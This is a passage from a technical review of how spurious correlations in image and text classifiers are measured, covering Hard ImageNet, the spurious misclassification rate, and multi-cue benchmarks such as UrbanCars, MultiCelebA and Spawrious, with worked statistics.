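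Small and thin objects also get low scores for a geometric reason. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. If a space bar is 100 pixels wide and 8 high, a correctly placed heatmap that highlights exactly the four cells containing it has an overlap of only 800/4,096, or about 20%. For comparison, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 18.44% on Hard ImageNet.

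Kang and colleagues tested GradCAM against a method that needs no filler. The transformers they studied divide an image into 196 patches, called tokens, and can process the image with a token missing. The researchers deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class dropped. They divided the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token is outside the box. A second version of the ratio uses the average drop in each region.

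Kang and colleagues calculated both indices again with GradCAM's values in place of the drops. On correctly classified images, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.20 to 0.33 for the maximum and below 0.1 for the average, depending on how the transformer was trained. GradCAM therefore often highlights regions whose removal makes little difference. The finding covers only transformers, whereas GradCAM was made for convolutional networks. They also had no images with known spurious cues on which to check their method.

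Their results still support the choice of classes in Hard ImageNet. Among correctly classified photographs, space bar and puck ranked in the top three by the maximum index for all three transformers, and balance beam, volleyball and miniskirt each ranked in the top ten for at least one. For space bar, the ratio averaged 4.99 with the conventionally trained transformer.

Kang and colleagues also built a noise-based index, conceptually similar to RFS, and applied it to 4,375 photographs from 20 classes. For individual photographs, the noise and token methods agreed on whether the background mattered more than the object in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the transformer and the index. Random guesses would agree half the time, so the lower end of that range is weak support for a conclusion about any single photograph.

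### Object size and position

RIVAL10 is a convenient baseline, but the objects in Hard ImageNet take up much less of the picture and are less often in the middle. Some are small, like a hockey puck. Others have a shape that fits badly in a square photograph, like a ski, or appear with something much larger, as a balance beam does with a gymnast. Each of these differences could affect all three measures even if the spurious cues were not unusually strong. When an object is small, hiding it leaves more of the photograph intact, ℓ∞ noise puts less total noise on it, and a coarse heatmap overlaps it poorly.

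Standard ImageNet preprocessing adds to the problem by resizing each photograph and cropping it to a central square. Moayeri and colleagues found that this removes at most 25% of any object in RIVAL10, but sometimes removes a Hard ImageNet object entirely. The network then has only the background to use, even in the "unaltered" condition.

Moayeri and colleagues treat size and position as a likely cause of the reliance, not as a flaw in the comparison. They note that models also relied more on the background for RIVAL10's bird class, which includes small finches. But size can't account for every class, since howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central. For these classes, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models rely on the background because dense foliage and the grass and dirt of a baseball field are easy to recognise.

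In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) scored each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by the average size of its bounding boxes and by how central they were. Balance beam had the smallest objects and volleyball had the least central ones. Both are Hard ImageNet classes. Fatima and colleagues then erased the objects, filled the gaps with generated background, and measured how often a ConvNeXt-Base network still predicted the right class. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes with small, off-centre objects, but the researchers call the correlation "rather weak".

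A correlation between classes can't separate size from everything else that differs between a balance beam and a toyshop. For that, Fatima and colleagues built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, in which the same objects appear at different sizes and in different places. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box, resized it to one of three sizes, and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of a background from which they had erased the original object. The background came either from the object's own photograph or from a photograph of another class, chosen at random. Three sizes, two positions and two kinds of background give 12 groups, each with 50 test images per class. ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 85.86% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, had these accuracies:

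| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.62% | 50.14% | 20.15% | 14.98% |
| 9/64 | 74.42% | 70.05% | 50.81% | 46.47% |
| 1/4 | 79.82% | 76.54% | 67.43% | 60.92% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points when a central object filled a quarter of the image, and by 39 when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by less than 10 points in every case. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern with size, losing 17 points for the largest objects and 34 for the smallest. Because the objects were the same at every size, this is good evidence that shrinking an object makes a network depend more on the background.

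A second version of the dataset shows that the background itself affects accuracy. Fatima and colleagues took backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often recognise with the object erased, including snorkel, volleyball and canoe. They took objects from ten classes that it recognised mainly by the object, nine of them dog breeds. With the object centred and at its largest size, accuracy fell from 83.2% on its own background to 45.4% on the new one, a loss of 38 points, compared with 12 in the first version. Some of the difference may arise because dog breeds are easy to confuse, but object size can't explain it because it was the same in both versions.

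The pasted images have defects that could inflate these losses. Each object is pasted as a rectangle that includes some of its old background, and shrinking it removes detail as well as area. Some backgrounds contain other objects, and the original object remains in those for which ImageNet lacked a bounding box. Fatima and colleagues also tested only one corner.

Small objects are also harder to classify in real photographs, whatever the network relies on. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on making transformers faster, sorts the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into tenths by the share of each that lies outside the object's bounding boxes. DeiT-Base classified about 85% correctly in the middle tenths and 69.00% in the tenth with the most background. The background evidently does not make up for a tiny object in most classes.

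Whether the index rises or falls with object size depends on which version is used. For the conventionally trained transformer of Kang and colleagues, the maximum index on correctly classified photographs averaged 0.88 when the bounding box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. The average index was 0.37 for the smaller boxes and 0.64 for the larger ones. The maximum index is biased when the box is small, since the largest of 180 values outside the box will often exceed the largest of 16 inside it.

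The difference between Hard ImageNet and RIVAL10 thus reflects both the strength of the surrounding cues and the size and position of the objects. Comparing photographs matched for object size would help to separate these factors. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a network can recognise skis in a garage, because skis are thin in almost any photograph.

### One score for the whole background

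All three measures divide a photograph into the object and everything else, so they can fail to distinguish classifiers that rely on different cues outside the object. For example, one classifier might recognise skis by the snow and another by the skier. If every test photograph contains both cues, both classifiers still predict "ski" when the skis are painted over. Noise on the background covers both the snow and the skier, so the two classifiers can have the same negative RFS. Their heatmaps would differ, but the alignment score counts only the overlap with the skis, which could be close to zero for each.

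The two classifiers would nevertheless fail on different images. The first would mislabel an empty snowfield, and the second would miss a pair of skis standing alone in a snowdrift. To tell the classifiers apart, a researcher would need photographs in which snow and skier appear separately, or a separate mask for each so that one can be removed without the other. Better masks of the skis would not help.

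## The spurious misclassification rate

The tests with masks combine everything outside the object into one score. A classifier's mistakes on unaltered photographs can help identify a particular cue. If it labels a dog sled "ski", the likely reason is the snow common to both classes, whereas the label "space bar" would suggest some other problem. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) based the spurious misclassification rate on such mistakes in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They use it for tasks with more than two classes, where they consider worst-group accuracy inadequate.

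### What the rate adds to group accuracy

Low accuracy on snowy dog sleds can have at least two causes. The snow may lead the network to answer "ski", or a network that is too small or had too few examples may never have learned what a dog sled looks like. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes the second cause in a weak classifier of dog breeds. The classifier's mistakes often came from underfitting (not learning the task well) or from confusion between breeds, rather than from shortcuts.

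Mulchandani and Kim therefore count only the errors that a particular cue would explain. Take a class c₁, a cue a₁ tied to it in training, and a second class c₂. The spurious misclassification rate (SMR) is the percentage of c₂ test images containing a₁ that the model assigns to c₁:

SMR(c₂ → c₁) = 100 × P(ŷ = c₁ | y = c₂, a₁ present)

Here y is the correct class and ŷ is the model's prediction. The remaining errors on the same images fall into a separate term:

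100% − accuracy on the group = SMR(c₂ → c₁) + percentage assigned to any other wrong class

In an invented example, two models with 15 classes to choose from each classify 100 photographs of dog sleds on snow.

| Model | Labeled "dog sled" | Labeled "ski" | Labeled as one of the other 13 classes | Group accuracy | SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 26 | 4 | 70% | 26% |
| B | 70 | 2 | 28 | 70% | 2% |

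Both models have the same accuracy on this group. Nearly all of Model A's errors are "ski" predictions, as one would expect if it relied on snow. Model B's errors are spread about evenly over the 14 wrong classes, which looks more like a general difficulty with dog sleds.

With only two classes, the spurious misclassification rate adds no information beyond accuracy, because every error goes to the other class. A Waterbirds model with 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land has a rate of 40%, even though some of those errors may not be caused by the background. Many benchmarks for spurious cues have two classes, which may be why later papers that adopt the measure are hard to find. Fazla and Hashemi (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, 2026) cite Mulchandani and Kim but define their own evaluation for two classes and two cue values, using worst-group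 accuracy.

### A line drawn through small photographs

The rate is easiest to interpret when the researcher controls the cue. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of very small photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Mulchandani and Kim made a version called CIFAR-10S by drawing a vertical line through the middle of some training images of one class, c₁. They set the line's pixels to the maximum value in the first colour channel. They then drew the same line on every test image of another class, c₂, and counted how many of these images a small convolutional network assigned to c₁.

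Every c₂ test image has the line, so nobody has to label the cue. The researchers could also adjust the cue's strength by widening the line or drawing it on more training images. The network assigned 58.0% of the c₂ images to c₁ when the line was a much stronger signal than the object, and 13.76% when it was only slightly stronger.

The lower figure, 13.76%, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the network confuses the two classes when there is no line. A network may confuse cats with dogs fairly often, but it will seldom confuse frogs with trucks. Mulchandani and Kim's other experiments on CIFAR-10S suggest that ordinary confusion was small. They drew the line on only 100 training images of c₁, and the final rate was close to zero if the network found those images easy and close to 100% if it found them hard. The c₂ test images had the line in both cases, so if the pair of classes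 was the same throughout, the near-zero result means that neither ordinary confusion nor the damage done by the line produced many c₁ predictions.

### Dog sleds labeled as skis

For Hard ImageNet, Mulchandani and Kim measured how often a network labeled dog sleds "ski". Photographs of both classes tend to contain snow, people, trees and hills. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 15 classes. Their chart of the rates has an axis from 15% to 35%, or roughly 8 to 17 of the 50 dog sled images in the validation set. The network never labeled a ski image "dog sled".

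In CIFAR-10S the line accompanied only one class in training, whereas snow accompanies both skis and dog sleds. *Spuriosity Rankings* calls this a spurious feature collision. If a cue correlates more strongly with one class than with another, a network may assign images of the second class to the first when the cue is prominent. Neuhaus describes the same mechanism as a "spurious shared feature" and gives the example of a classifier that labeled bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". Snow would therefore lead a network to mistake dog sleds for skis only if it correlated more strongly with skis.

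Mulchandani and Kim changed the training set in a way that would produce this imbalance. They kept only 59 dog sled images, chosen for their minimal spurious cues, and 100 ski images drawn at random. They left the other 13 classes unchanged, typically with well over a thousand images each. The training images therefore showed snow mostly with skis, which could explain why the errors were all in one direction.

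The change also brings back the ambiguity that the rate was supposed to remove. Mulchandani and Kim give too little training data as one alternative explanation for low worst-group accuracy. It may also explain errors on dog sled, which had 59 training images, about a twentieth of the usual number.

Scarcity alone would not favour "ski", though, because that class was also rare in training. A network that fell back on common classes would more often choose one of the other 13. The errors suggest that photographs of dog sleds and skis have something visible in common. It could be the snow or the trees, but it could also be the objects, because a sled's runners look like skis. Some dog sled photographs may also show a person on skis.

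The choice of the 59 images may have made the task harder in another way. If Mulchandani and Kim used Hard ImageNet's ranking to choose them, many of the images probably showed few or no dogs, because three of the five features behind the ranking for this class respond to dogs. The network would then have had little chance to learn to use dogs, the cue that most clearly distinguishes a typical dog sled photograph from a ski photograph. If they chose by eye, looking for images without snow, people, trees and hills, the images could still have shown dogs.

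The rate for this altered dataset is therefore not an estimate for the original one. The ResNet-50 that Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned on all the Hard ImageNet training images was 94.25% accurate, so it made about 43 errors on 750 validation images. If eight to 17 of those were dog sled images classified as ski, this one class pair would account for about a fifth to two-fifths of all errors. That is possible, but the altered training set more likely caused most of these eight to 17 errors.

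### Images with and without the cue

The definition covers only c₂ images that contain the cue, but Hard ImageNet has no labels for snow, people, trees or hills, so Mulchandani and Kim count all dog sled images. Suppose 40 of the 50 images show snow and the network labels 10 of the 50 "ski". If all ten errors are on snowy images, the rate is 25% with snow and zero without it, which is good evidence that snow matters. If eight are on snowy images and two are on the others, the rate is 20% in both sets, and snow seems to make no difference. The rate over all 50 images is 20% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

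Labeling snow in 50 photographs would take a few minutes. Hills and trees are harder to label because someone has to decide how much of a hill counts. A researcher could also sort the images by cue strength, using the adversarially trained network that ranked the training images. The spurious gap in *Spuriosity Rankings* compares the ten validation images in each class with the strongest cues to the ten with the weakest. The same split would show whether "ski" errors are more common among dog sleds with strong cues, but not which cue was responsible.

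### The precision of a rate from 50 images

Ten errors in 50 images give a rate of 20%, but another 50 photographs of dog sleds could easily give 14% or 26%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples. For an observed proportion p in n images, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.20, n = 50 and z = 1.96 (for a 95% interval), the limits are about 11% and 33%. Zero errors from ski to dog sled in 50 images give an interval from zero to about 7%, so the true rate in that direction could still be a few percent.

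Small samples matter most when researchers compare training methods. Suppose a new method reduces the errors on the same 50 images from ten to five. The evidence for an improvement is strongest if the method corrects five errors and adds none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all five would go the same way in one case out of 16, which does not meet the usual standard of one in 20. Repeating the training with different random seeds reduces the effect of variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 50 images.

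Estimating a rate near 20% to within five percentage points would take about 250 dog sled images. Mulchandani and Kim left several times that many out of their training set. However, the ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, which included these images with their correct labels, so it would probably make fewer errors on them than on new ones. A fair test would require new photographs or a network trained from scratch.

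### Adding a baseline

Even a precise rate includes the errors the network would make without the cue. Mulchandani and Kim provide a baseline in an experiment on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all examples with negation words from the training set and then added the word "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. In testing, they added "never" to pairs from the other two classes and measured worst-group accuracy.

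| Training examples with "never" | Worst-group accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.42% | 32.58% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% | 44.78% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% | 98.96% |

Only about 12 percentage points of the 44.78% can be attributed to what the network learned about the word "never" from the 100 easy examples. The baseline in the first row accounts for the rest. Some of the errors counted in that row may be correct predictions, because adding "never" to a sentence can change whether it follows from another. There is no corresponding baseline for dog sleds and skis, such as the rate for a network trained on equally few images of both classes but with snow equally common in each.

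Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a very similar measure for text classifiers, but include a baseline. They take examples that contain a pattern, such as a negation word, but don't belong to the class associated with it, and compute how often the model predicts that class. They compare this rate with a control rate from examples that lack the pattern, using a one-sided two-proportion test. Unlike Mulchandani and Kim, they combine all the classes other than the associated one.

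The same calculation for dog sleds would need a second set of photographs without snow. If the network labels 10 of 50 snowy dog sleds "ski" and 2 of 50 snowless ones, the difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 28. The interval excludes zero, so the network does seem to predict "ski" more often when there is snow, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The two sets should also match in every other respect, which is difficult with real photographs. Where there is no snow, dogs may be pulling a cart with wheels, and a cart looks less like a pair of skis than a sled does. Ravuru and Srivastava, who work with text, treat a raised rate only as a reason to investigate further, because other differences between the examples could have caused it. They then use a language model to rewrite each example without the pattern but with the same meaning, and measure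 how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. After this step, they counted BERT, a common language model, as relying on nine of the ten patterns they had found in the training data, and RoBERTa, a related model, as relying on six.

### The spurious score

Comparing an image with an altered copy of itself removes most of the matching problem. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, did this three years before Mulchandani and Kim's paper. They added a pattern, such as a small square in the corner or faint random noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of a target class. In testing, they gave the network each image both with and without the pattern. Their spurious score is the fraction of test images x that satisfy:

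f(x with pattern) − f(x) > ε

Here f is the probability that the network assigns to the target class, and the threshold ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for the ten-class datasets that Yang and colleagues used. The threshold prevents tiny numerical differences from affecting the score. Yang and colleagues report similar conclusions with other thresholds.

The score can detect reliance that does not change any prediction. If the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" from 0.05 to 0.25 for a photograph of a ship, but the network still predicts "ship", the image counts towards the spurious score but not the spurious misclassification rate. An increase from 0.46 to 0.52 changes the prediction to "airplane" but is below the score's threshold, so the image counts only towards the misclassification rate.

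Yang and colleagues found that adding the strongest noise pattern to just three training images, out of 50,000 or more, significantly raised the spurious score. This happened for both target classes they tried in each of three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard evaluation would have missed the problem.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks that never saw the pattern. These networks also lost accuracy when a strong pattern was added to the test images, which shows that a pattern can disrupt a prediction without being a learned cue. Starting from zero examples lets them separate this disruption from what the network learned about the pattern. The spurious misclassification rate also helps separate the two, because general damage to an image is less likely than a learned cue to send most of the errors to one particular class.

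Natural cues such as snow are harder to add to a photograph than a square, so Yang and colleagues studied them with NICO++, which labels each photograph with both an object and a context, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed all images of one context from the training set, then put back a few that combined it with a single target class, for example airplanes in autumn. They counted how many test images of other objects in autumn the network labeled "airplane", and compared this with the count for networks trained without any autumn images.

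This count is close to a spurious misclassification rate for all the other classes combined. Unlike the dog sled test, it has a context label for every image and a baseline from networks that never saw the context in training. Ten added images, less than 0.02% of the training set, produced a significant increase in five of nine trials. At the usual 5% level, nine tests would produce an average of about 0.45 false positives by chance, so five is convincing. However, "autumn" includes leaves, colours and light, and the count does not show which of them the network used.

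### One pair out of 210

Hard ImageNet's 15 classes form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of classes, and the dog sled test covers one of them. The rate for one pair is hard to interpret without the others. If the network also labels many dog sleds "patio" or "seat belt", the "ski" errors probably reflect a general problem with dog sleds. If a researcher picks the pair after seeing the errors, its rate will tend to be higher than on new images.

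Picking out a pair that happened to have many errors could not explain a rate as high as 20%. Moayeri and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassified 5.75% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, each pair would have an average of 0.2 errors in 50 images. About four of the 210 pairs would then have two or more errors by chance, so chance could easily explain a rate of 4% in a selected pair. A rate of 20% would take ten errors in one pair, which would be practically impossible by chance.

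A table of all the pairs, called a confusion matrix, would also allow a better test of the explanation. If shared cues cause the errors, most of the errors should be in pairs with similar surroundings. Balance beams and horizontal bars both appear with gymnasts, and snorkels and swimming caps both appear with people in water. Choosing such pairs in advance and adding up their errors would give a more precise result than any one pair.

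*Spawrious* reports such a matrix for a dataset with controlled backgrounds. In one of its hard settings, the standard network's most common error was to label dachshunds "Labrador". The dachshunds in the test images stood in snow, the most common background for Labradors in training. Every class had the same number of images, so a shortage of dachshunds cannot explain these errors, whereas a shortage of dog sleds might explain those in Mulchandani and Kim's test.

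### Cues that cause no errors

A complete matrix for Hard ImageNet, with baselines and intervals, would still not separate the effect of snow from the effects of the people, trees and hills that appear with it. Comparing photographs with and without snow helps only if the other three cues are equally common in both sets, but in real photographs snow and hills often appear together.

A low rate is also weaker evidence of little or no reliance on spurious correlations than Mulchandani and Kim suggest. The rate can only detect reliance on a cue that leads to the wrong class. Dogs are a spurious cue for "dog sled", and a network that recognises dog sleds by their dogs will rarely label them "ski", however much snow there is. Its rate could be close to zero even if it does not use the sled at all. A network may also rely on both cues, with snow favouring "ski" and dogs favouring "dog sled", and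 still answer correctly. It would fail on a sled in the snow with no dogs, because the only remaining spurious cue favours "ski".

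## Benchmarks with several inserted cues

ImageNet probably contains few photographs of skis with snow but no skier, or with a skier but no snow, and it has no labels for finding them. Some researchers therefore build datasets in which they control each cue. For each image, they choose the class, draw a value for every cue with a set probability, and assemble or select a picture to match. They know which of these cues each image contains, and they can include as many unusual combinations in the test set as they like.

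### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) extended the Waterbirds design from one spurious cue to two. Each image in its dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the centre, a second object to the car's right and a background scene. The classifier must decide whether the car is an "urban" or a "country" type, and the second object and the background are the spurious cues.

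| Part of the image | Urban | Country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Sedans, hatchbacks, coupes | Pickup trucks, vans, SUVs | Stanford Cars |
| Background | Alley, crosswalk, downtown, gas station, garage, driveway | Forest road, field road, desert road | Places |
| Second object | Fire hydrant, stop sign, street sign, parking meter, traffic light | Cow, horse, sheep | LVIS |

Li and colleagues used a segmentation network to cut out the cars and to find and discard any background photograph that already showed a person, a car or one of the second objects. An extra object, such as a cow, would have weakened their control over the cues. They scaled the square around each car to half the width of the image and the square around each second object to a quarter.

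They set the strength of each cue at 95%, following Waterbirds. An urban car thus has an urban background with a probability of 0.95 and an urban second object with a probability of 0.95, and neither draw affects the other. With y as the class, b as the background and c as the second object:

P(b, c | y) = P(b | y) × P(c | y)

Both cues take their common value in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the training images. Each class has 4,000 training images, which gives these groups:

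| Background | Second object | Share of training images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 190 |
| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 190 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 10 |

Only ten images of urban cars show both a country background and a farm animal, whereas the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. A third cue of the same strength would reduce the rarest group to an expected 0.5 images per class, so adding cues quickly requires a much larger dataset or weaker correlations.

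The cues are independent only within a class. Over the whole training set, the background and the second object match each other in 90.5% of images, because both tend to match the car. Only the 380 images per class with exactly one uncommon cue, 190 for each cue, allow a network to learn that the two cues do not always match.

The UrbanCars validation and test sets have 500 images each and contain all the combinations equally often. UrbanCars also keeps separate masks for the car and the second object, so a researcher can remove a cow, for example, and leave everything else in place. Hard ImageNet has only a single object mask, which doesn't let a researcher remove a skier in the same way.

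### Three gaps instead of the worst group

Two classes and two cues with two values each make eight groups. A classifier that relies on both cues usually does worst where both are uncommon, so worst-group accuracy describes only its performance there. Suppose one classifier uses the car and the background, while another uses the car and the second object. If each is right 55% of the time when its own cue is uncommon, both have a worst-group accuracy of 55%, even though the first often misclassifies sedans in a forest and the second often misclassifies sedans beside a cow.

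Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each one compares the accuracy on part of the test set with the in-distribution accuracy, the same training-weighted average that Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds:

- **Background gap:** accuracy with only the background uncommon, minus in-distribution accuracy.
- **Object gap:** accuracy with only the second object uncommon, minus in-distribution accuracy.
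- **Combined gap:** accuracy with both uncommon, minus in-distribution accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the standard method six times and averaged the results. In-distribution accuracy was 97.6%. The background gap was −15.3 percentage points, the object gap was −11.2, and the combined gap was −69.2, a much larger drop than the other two added together.

Subtracting the gaps from 97.6% gives accuracies of 82.3% with an uncommon background, 86.4% with an uncommon object and 28.4% with both. For the weighted average to be 97.6%, accuracy must be about 99.2% in the remaining group, where both cues are common. As in Waterbirds, a classifier could reach 95% using the background alone, so the 97.6% average is weak evidence that the network recognises cars.

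The 28.4% accuracy is strong evidence that the network relied on the cues. If it had merely failed to learn from ten images per class, its accuracy would have been near chance, about 50%. The much lower result suggests that the forest and the cow led it to classify the images as "country".

The results do not establish that the network relied more on the background than on the second object. Each of the two single-cue gaps is based on about 125 of the 500 test images, and the 4.1-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error of about 4.6 points.

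Li and colleagues also helped standard training by keeping the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, a choice that requires cue labels. This seems to have made little difference, because the combined gap was −68.5 when they chose using only the background labels and −68.8 using only the object labels.

A network can rely substantially on a cue even when its gap for that cue is small. In the background test, a sedan on a forest road still has a fire hydrant or a traffic light next to it, which favours the right answer. Li and colleagues describe the background shortcut as absent in these images, but the forest road is evidence for the wrong class. The gap therefore compares a misleading background with a mostly helpful one. UrbanCars has no neutral background, so it cannot show the effect of removing the cue.

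Another check uses the labels instead of the gaps. The cues are unrelated to the class in the validation set, so a network that ignored the background would match the background label about half the time. After one pass through the training data, the network's "urban" and "country" answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%, so the background had more influence, at least early in training.

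### Digits with several colours

Earlier datasets with several cues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A network can recognise plain MNIST digits almost perfectly, so if it fails when a colour changes, the cause is probably not that the digits are hard to recognise.

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, in which each image has one colour on the left and another on the right. Both colours correlate with the digit in training. Earlier evaluations had considered only one cue, so the dataset was built to test whether a training method could deal with two at once.

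*Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a small three-layer network given standard training on this dataset. Accuracy was 100.0% when both colours were common, 96.5% when only the right colour was uncommon, 79.5% when only the left one was, and 20.8% when both were. The average over the four conditions, 74.2%, would not show that an uncommon left colour lowered accuracy more than an uncommon right one.

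Biased MNIST, from *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) by Shrestha and colleagues, allows a wider range of cues and correlations. Each cue has ten possible values, one for each digit. With probability p it takes the value tied to the digit, and otherwise it takes one of the other nine at random. Shrestha and colleagues usually set p to 0.7, so 70% of the ones might be green and 70% of the twos red. In the test set p is 0.1, which makes all ten values equally likely and removes the correlation. Each cue can also have its own p.

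Because each cue takes its usual value with a probability of only 0.7, exceptions are much more common than in UrbanCars. If the draws are independent, two cues both differ from their usual values in 9% of the training images, compared with 0.25% in UrbanCars. But ten digits and two cues with ten values each make 1,000 groups, and a third cue makes 10,000, which leaves an average of six of MNIST's 60,000 training images per group. One aim of the dataset was to test whether methods could cope with a large number of groups.

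Li and colleagues built UrbanCars partly because they considered the cues in these MNIST datasets unrealistic. This objection matters most when the datasets are used to predict how networks behave on photographs. A coloured patch is easier to detect than a farm animal, so a network may rely on it more heavily or learn it sooner. The simple images are an advantage, however, when checking whether a measure can distinguish two cues.

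### Real faces in chosen proportions

MultiCelebA controls the combinations of cues without altering the photographs. Kim and colleagues built it from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. The classifier must decide whether a face has high cheekbones. The main spurious cues are gender and age, as labeled in CelebA, and a third is whether the mouth is slightly open.

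In the training set, most people with high cheekbones are young women and most people without them are old men. Kim and colleagues selected photographs so that gender and age each matched this pattern 95.3% of the time. Both match in 90.82% of images, only gender matches in 4.48%, only age matches in 4.48%, and neither matches in 0.22%. Two independent cues of that strength would give the same shares, so the design is almost the same as that of UrbanCars.

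Li and colleagues had criticised earlier tests with several face attributes because nobody had checked that networks learned the chosen attributes as shortcuts. Kim and colleagues chose their attributes after analysing which ones correlated strongly with the cheekbone label. The results of standard training also suggest that the network used both main cues. The table compares these results with those for the other two datasets. Depending on the dataset, cue 1 is the background, gender or the left colour, and cue 2 is the second object, age or the right colour.

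| Cues in the test image | UrbanCars | MultiCelebA | Multi-Color MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both common | about 99.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Only cue 1 uncommon | 82.3% | 58.2% | 79.5% |
| Only cue 2 uncommon | 86.4% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| Both uncommon | 28.4% | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% |

In MultiCelebA, a gender uncommon for the class lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 58.2%, while an uncommon age lowered it only to 89.2%. Both cues were equally correlated with the class in training, so correlation strength can't explain the difference. Gender may be easier for the network to detect than age, which would fit Bell and colleagues' argument that how easily a cue is learned matters as well as its frequency.

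Each column comes from a different network (a ResNet-50 for the cars, a ResNet-18 for the faces and a three-layer network for the digits) and a very different task, so comparing rows within a column is safer than comparing columns. In each dataset, accuracy is far lower with two uncommon cues than with one.

Kim and colleagues also tested networks on the third cue, the open mouth, without retraining them. Accuracy was 11.1% on images in which gender, age and mouth were all uncommon. Such images make up 0.07% of the training set, roughly a third of the 0.22% in which gender and age are both uncommon. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the group's smaller size. But the networks had the same training data in both tests, and only the division of the test images changed, so reliance on the mouth is at least as plausible an explanation.

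*BiasEdit* (2026) uses a version of CelebA in which the task is to recognise smiling, and smiling correlates with being female and young. Standard training reached 96.62% in distribution and 46.90% on the worst group. The comparison's only measure of robustness is the worst-group result, so readers can't tell how much of the loss comes from gender and how much from age.

Real photographs also contain attributes that the designers did not choose. *Attention IoU* (2025), an analysis of what networks attend to in CelebA, notes that earlier researchers found inconsistent labels for some attributes, including big lips and heavy makeup. Others found unlabeled cues, such as hair length and the visible area of hair. Hair length probably differs between the men and women in MultiCelebA, so the 40-point drop for gender may be partly due to hair length. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the cow is a separate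 object that the designers can move independently.

### Spawrious and many-to-many correlations

*Spawrious* varies only one type of cue, the background, but uses six backgrounds and relates them to four classes of dog: bulldog, dachshund, Labrador and corgi. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, generated the pictures from descriptions that specified the breed and location and varied the fur, pose and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images.

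In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own usual background in 97% of its images in one part of the training set and 87% in another. The rest of its images use a background shared by all breeds. The test set puts each breed on another breed's usual background. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. The test set swaps these pairs of backgrounds. The table shows both versions at the level the researchers call hard.

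| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Mostly jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach and snow | Desert and mountain |
| Dachshund | Mostly mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach and snow | Desert and mountain |
| Labrador | Mostly snow, some beach | Desert | Mountain and desert | Beach and snow |
| Corgi | Mostly desert, some beach | Jungle | Mountain and desert | Beach and snow |

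In the many-to-many version, each background narrows the choice to two breeds. Snow, for example, leaves bulldog and dachshund, and the network has to look at the dog to decide between them. The two pairs of breeds correlate perfectly with the two pairs of backgrounds, but checking only whether each background belongs to a single class would miss this. A classifier that used the background to choose between the pairs would choose the wrong one for every test image and score zero, below the 25% expected from guessing.

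A ResNet-50 with standard training had these accuracies on the test sets:

| Correlation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.49% | 76.60% | 71.32% |
| Many-to-many | 83.80% | 53.05% | 58.70% |

All the training methods tested reached 98% to 99% accuracy on new images with the same correlations as the training set. The accuracy drops in the table therefore come from the change of background rather than from difficulty telling the breeds apart on familiar backgrounds.

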